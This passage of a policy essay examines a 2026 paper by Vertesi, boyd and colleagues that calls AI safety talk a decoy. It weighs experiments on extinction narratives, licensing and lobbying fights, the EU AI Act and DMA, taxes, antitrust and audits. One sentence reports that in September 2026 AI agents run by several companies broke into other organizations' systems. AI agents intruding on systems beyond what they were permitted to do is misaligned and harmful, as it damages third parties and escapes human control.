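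Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't show whether studying the arguments persuades people or whether only people who were already worried study them.

Vertesi and colleagues could answer that independence doesn't matter, because a decoy works no matter who makes it. When Hinton says AI might overpower humanity, an investor may conclude that AI is worth a lot of money. This is plausible, but the effect depends on the audience. If a legislature believed Hinton, it might halt the training of larger models, which would cost the same investor dearly.

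### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The charge that talk of existential risk is a distraction was common in 2023. That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly response, criticizes the editorial. Experiments can test whether such talk distracts people, unlike a claim about motives.

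In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read no headlines, while the others read five news headlines with short introductions. Some read only about existential risks, some only about immediate harms and some only about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent.

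Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be. If existential risk crowds out other concerns, the people who had read about it should have rated immediate harms lower.

| Effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
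| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. In the second study, readers of the existential headlines did think immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The other effects on immediate harms in the second and third studies also weren't significant after the correction.

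In the third study, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes was not an advocate of extinction warnings, and called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but objects to that description.

These experiments are good evidence against the popular version of the charge, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend it on mergers, and foundations and newspapers have limited budgets. The harms that Hoes and Gilardi highlight, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, also don't include the concentration of power, the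 harm that matters most to Vertesi and colleagues.

Researchers could also test that version by counting hearings, grants and news stories about the ownership and financing of AI before and after May 2023, and comparing them with the attention paid to extinction. If attention to ownership and financing fell as attention to extinction rose, that would support the safety decoy claim, particularly if it happened at the institutions that had taken up existential risk. Vertesi and colleagues don't attempt such a count.

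Another reason to doubt that warnings of extinction threaten the companies much is that few voters may act on them. A July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters found that 70 percent agreed with the extinction statement. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that campaigns built on that message have not produced sustained public action. It tested messages on 1,063 people, and concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. The lack of public action may be part of why an executive can sign a statement about extinction.

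### Whether capabilities matter

Vertesi and colleagues argue that the lasting effects of AI will come from networks of power and "not the capabilities of an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". Chatbots and video generators are a narrow description of the technology in 2026. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues warn against attributing human minds to these systems and note that the systems' accuracy can decline in long conversations. But they also say that language models produce long, original and appropriate text on a wide range of subjects. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue, with some autonomy, the goals people give it, whether or not it has intentions of its own.

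That combination worries FLI, which locates the danger in AI's competence, not in malice or consciousness. Studying investors and data centers can help explain why a company released an autonomous system and who profits from it, but not what the system will do with access to a hospital's patient records. Two companies might have the same backers and political allies, while one sells a tool for drawing cartoons and the other sells a tool that can break into computer networks. A regulator would need to test the products to know which was more dangerous.

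boyd herself asked for tests of this kind in 2023. In boyd (2026), *New Paper Alert*, a blog post about the decoys paper, she wrote that "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances". The two positions are compatible if tests are useful but insufficient, and the paper does say that its authors don't want to denigrate technical work on AI's social effects. Calling safety a decoy makes that harder to remember.

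The authors' best reply holds regardless of what AI can do. "Whether or not AGI appears or robots take our jobs," they write, society will have to live with the structures left behind by the race to build it. The companies would still own the data centers and keep their influence over governments if progress stopped tomorrow, and a few of them would control AGI if it arrived next year. Somebody needs to check their power in either case, and can do so without first settling the argument about timelines.

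This is a strong reason to work on the concentration of power, but not a reason to treat work on catastrophic risk as a distraction. A system that people couldn't control would be dangerous whether it belonged to a monopoly, a small firm or a public agency. People who fear extinction also have good reason to care who owns an AI company and who can overrule its managers, because a firm that answers to nobody can ignore its own safety tests.

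## The case for regulating money and market power

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues want accountability to extend beyond AI products to the network behind them, which includes investors, cloud providers, chipmakers, politicians and data center owners. They build on the work of the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied how Rupert Murdoch assembled a media empire. They use *network power* to mean the power to arrange relations among firms, investors, governments and infrastructure to one's own advantage.

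Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's computers. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff found that this partnership, and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, required the AI company to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. A start-up with a better model would still need backers, chips and data centers, and its rivals already control many of them. Vertesi and colleagues say that chips and access to data centers work as currencies in these deals, though nobody regulates them as currencies.

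boyd was already writing about this in 2023. In an April post, *Too Big to Challenge?*, she found it disturbing that five technology companies made up a quarter of the S&P 500, since pensions, university endowments and retirement accounts all depend on the stock market. She ended by wondering whether "obsessing over AI" was a "strategic distraction". By February 2026 the political economy of AI was one of her three new research projects, according to boyd (2026), in *Fake Data, Upcoming Book, and the Political Economy of AI*. That June she took themes from the decoys paper to the Oxford Internet Institute's 25th anniversary, in a lecture called "Dreaming of a Networked World". The second half, boyd wrote afterwards, included new data on what teenagers think of AI.

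### Why one company is a poor target

Vertesi and colleagues argue that if a government puts pressure on one company or product, the rest of the network rearranges itself. Uber avoided taxi rules by calling itself a "transportation network company", and Facebook avoided media rules by saying it wasn't a broadcaster. An AI company can avoid one country's labor laws by sending data-labeling work to another country.

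They don't think chief executives are the right target either, because boards and investors limit what an executive can do. Sam Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023 supports this view. Microsoft offered to hire him, nearly all the staff threatened to follow, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to fire him, but it couldn't uphold the decision against the company's largest investor and its employees.

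Two of their decoys are debates that overlook this network. The *ontological decoy* is the argument over what AI really is, which never ends because companies benefit from a term vague enough to attract money to almost anything. The *disruption decoy* is the debate over which jobs AI will replace, which draws attention away from how investors and large companies use the upheaval to gather power.

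Data centers are harder to rearrange than a contract or a job title. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, calls them the industry's "Achilles heel" because they give people a visible place to push back. Ballot measures to curb data centers passed overwhelmingly in the November 2026 midterms, and the incoming governor of Texas had campaigned for a moratorium. But a company that loses a vote in one county can often build in the next, which is the kind of rearrangement the paper predicts.

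### When companies ask for rules

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate his industry through a new agency that would license AI developers and set safety standards. Vertesi and colleagues see this as a prime example of a *regulatory decoy*, in which powerful companies seek regulation to strengthen their own position. They compare it to the way railroad owners once helped write laws that favored established lines over newcomers.

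Suppose a license costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 percent of it on the license, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The larger company might willingly accept the expense if it drove the smaller one out of the market.

Altman's proposal fits this less well than the paper suggests. Vertesi and colleagues say he asked for "a limited number of licenses", but he proposed licensing any effort above a certain level of capability, with no cap on the number of licenses. He also told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source developers. Still, any newcomer trying to catch up would have needed a license once it crossed the threshold.

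His later change of position is better evidence for them. In May 2025, under a different president, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Models had become more capable by then, so someone who had wanted licenses for safety had more reason to want them. Competition from China had also grown, which might explain some of the change.

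boyd's tone changed over the same period. Some weeks before Altman's hearing, she had still thought such requests seemed sincere. In her March 2025 talk, published by Tech Policy Press, she said that people who profit from disruption have good reason to "enroll policymakers into their project", because laws could reduce their gains. That June, on AI for All Tomorrows, she summed up the companies' 19th-century playbook as "regulate so that my competitor can't possibly operate". She didn't say what had changed her mind.

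Historians disagree about who drove the federal regulation of American railroads. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that the railroads wanted it because it would end their price wars. Others give more weight to the farmers and merchants who demanded the 1887 railroad law because they thought the railroads were cheating them. Both accounts can be partly right, since a company can profit from a law that its customers also need. Altman's motives therefore don't settle whether licensing was a good idea.

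### When companies fight them

AI companies have also spent heavily to stop regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and it makes developers report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

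The fight moved into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, gave $20 million to an opposing group.

boyd appears to have taken no public position on any of these three bills. In her interview with boyd and Doyuran, held in November 2024, she correctly expected Washington to deregulate and the states to pass conflicting laws of their own, but she didn't name an AI bill.

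All this poses a problem for the idea of a regulatory decoy. Vertesi and colleagues write that taking part in "regulatory (or de-regulatory) processes" suits the Project of AI. Their claim is therefore as hard to test as the one about the safety decoy, because both asking for a law and fighting one would confirm it.

A narrower, testable version is that large companies support rules that cost their rivals more and oppose rules that cost themselves more. The heaviest duties in the California and New York bills fall on the largest developers, so those developers should resist them. OpenAI, Google and Meta did resist California's SB 1047. But that also means the bill was not a way for incumbents to shut out newcomers, and a critic who dismissed it as a regulatory decoy would have sided with the incumbents.

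A large company backing a costly rule that exempts its smaller rivals would be evidence against the narrower version. Anthropic's support for SB 53 comes close, but the company already published much of what the law requires, so it gave up little by endorsing it.

A harder case came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development after AI agents run by several companies had broken into other organizations' systems. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI, wins". Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, treats such warnings from chief executives as misdirection. A slowdown would delay Anthropic's next products, but if it applied to every company, it would also hold back those trying to overtake Anthropic. The way to tell concern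 about safety from commercial self-interest is to see whether a leading company will accept limits that let others catch up.

### Products or gatekeepers

Vertesi and colleagues find the same problem in Europe, where politicians are keener to hold the industry to account. Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, for instance, so its maker has to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Vertesi and colleagues see this as techno-legal solutionism and also object that the Act often lets companies assess their own systems.

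Much of the Act is not yet in force. Its first bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

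The paper favors the approach of another EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates companies designated as *gatekeepers*. A company normally qualifies if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either is worth at least €75 billion or has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' products or combine a person's data across services without consent. The European Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue.

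On an Android phone, for example, the AI Act addresses whether an AI system is safe and properly documented, while the DMA addresses whether Google, which controls Android, gives competitors' assistants the access they need to work as well as its own. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying what Google must do to give rival AI services that access. If this succeeded, users would have more assistants to choose from, but none of them would be less likely to give dangerous medical advice as a result.

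The contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests. The DMA often works through product design, such as screens that ask users to choose a browser, and the AI Act places extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to build.

The DMA also covers only part of the network that worries Vertesi and colleagues. The EU adopted it before ChatGPT appeared, and its list of services doesn't name chatbots, though some might qualify as search engines or virtual assistants. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was among the first six gatekeepers named in 2023. The law also doesn't stop a cloud company from investing in an AI company that then spends the money on the investor's cloud services. Vertesi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the EU is less interested in challenging the Project of AI than in building a European version.

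### Taxes and antitrust

For the United States, the paper suggests higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to loopholes that "allow investors to hoard wealth". It covers these measures in one sentence and does not explain what they would do.

Capital gains are the profits from selling assets such as shares. The top federal rate on assets held for more than a year is 20 percent, plus a surcharge of 3.8 percent, while the top rate on wages is 37 percent. An investor who makes $100 million on AI shares therefore owes $23.8 million. If Congress applied the top wage rate and kept the surcharge, the investor would owe $40.8 million and have $17 million less to spend on investments or political campaigns.

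But the investor owes the tax only when they sell. They can borrow against the shares and spend that money instead, and heirs owe no income tax on gains from before the owner's death. These are probably the sort of loopholes the authors have in mind, though they don't name any. A larger difficulty is where the money comes from. On the podcast, boyd said that venture capital firms invest on behalf of public pension plans and university endowments, which are largely exempt from the tax. Microsoft and Nvidia pay corporate tax instead, so a higher rate would mostly affect founders, fund managers and wealthy individuals.

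Antitrust law fits the problem better because it deals directly with mergers, exclusive contracts and control of supplies. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over its dominance of internet search. In September 2025, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI assistant, Gemini, so a case about search also limited Google's power in AI. But the remedies took five years, and the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

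People who worry about catastrophic risk might hesitate to break up the largest companies, because that could leave more laboratories racing one another. Antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. Vertesi and colleagues don't discuss this conflict. A government could avoid part of it by setting the same safety rules for every company, though that would mean regulating the technology as well as the market.

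### Audits and the people AI harms

The proposals depart most sharply from the usual approach to AI accountability, which involves finding a harmful system, auditing it and making its owner fix it. Vertesi and colleagues think even this work can serve the Project of AI. If critics find bias in a company's hiring software, for example, the company can correct the bias and sell the software more widely, so the critics have improved the product without reducing the company's power.

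Researchers at Data & Society, the institute boyd founded, have put more faith in assessment. In a 2024 policy brief, *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese argue that governments need people trained in the social sciences and humanities to judge how AI works in practice. Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf made a related case the same month in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. boyd wrote neither, but both apply the sociotechnical approach of the paper on five traps. Both would use it within the regulatory process, while the 2026 paper expresses doubt that this process reaches those with the most power.

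Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a team that included Data & Society researchers checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their software was covered, so a missing audit didn't prove a violation. This supports the suspicion that audits can create an illusion of accountability, but it also shows that a better law would take that decision away from employers.

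Tax and antitrust policy do little for someone already harmed by an AI system. A job applicant rejected by biased software needs to find out that software made the decision, get evidence of the bias, and have someone order a remedy. A higher capital gains tax provides none of this. More competition among software makers might help eventually, but employers choose the software, and they may not care whether it treats applicants fairly.

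A lawsuit over one death shows that the two kinds of accountability can work together. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology without buying the company. A federal judge let the claims against both companies proceed, and they agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia's lawyers started with the harm from a single product and traced business ties to a much larger company, as Vertesi and colleagues recommend.

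They reply to such objections that no single field will solve the problem and that "a plethora of interventions are needed." They could add that compensating one family leaves investors free to finance the next careless product. That is a fair case for both compensating families and regulating investors. But they also call the political and economic layer "the most pressing, urgent issue" that AI raises, without comparing it with the others.

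boyd told Doyuran that she never has an "answer", only ideas for the next intervention, and that these often backfire. By that standard the three remedies need a way to tell whether they are working. The paper doesn't offer one, but a government could track how much of the country's AI computing capacity the five largest owners control, or how many new AI companies raise money without a cloud provider among their backers. If a tax or an antitrust case left those figures unchanged after several years, it would be time to try something else.

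Marwick, who has written several papers with boyd, wants regulators to have more capacity, Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law and companies to give researchers access to data. Politicians are already making proposals, though scholars haven't settled whether to regulate money or products. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November 2026, campaigned for a public "AI dividend" and for a federal agency to regulate the most powerful models.
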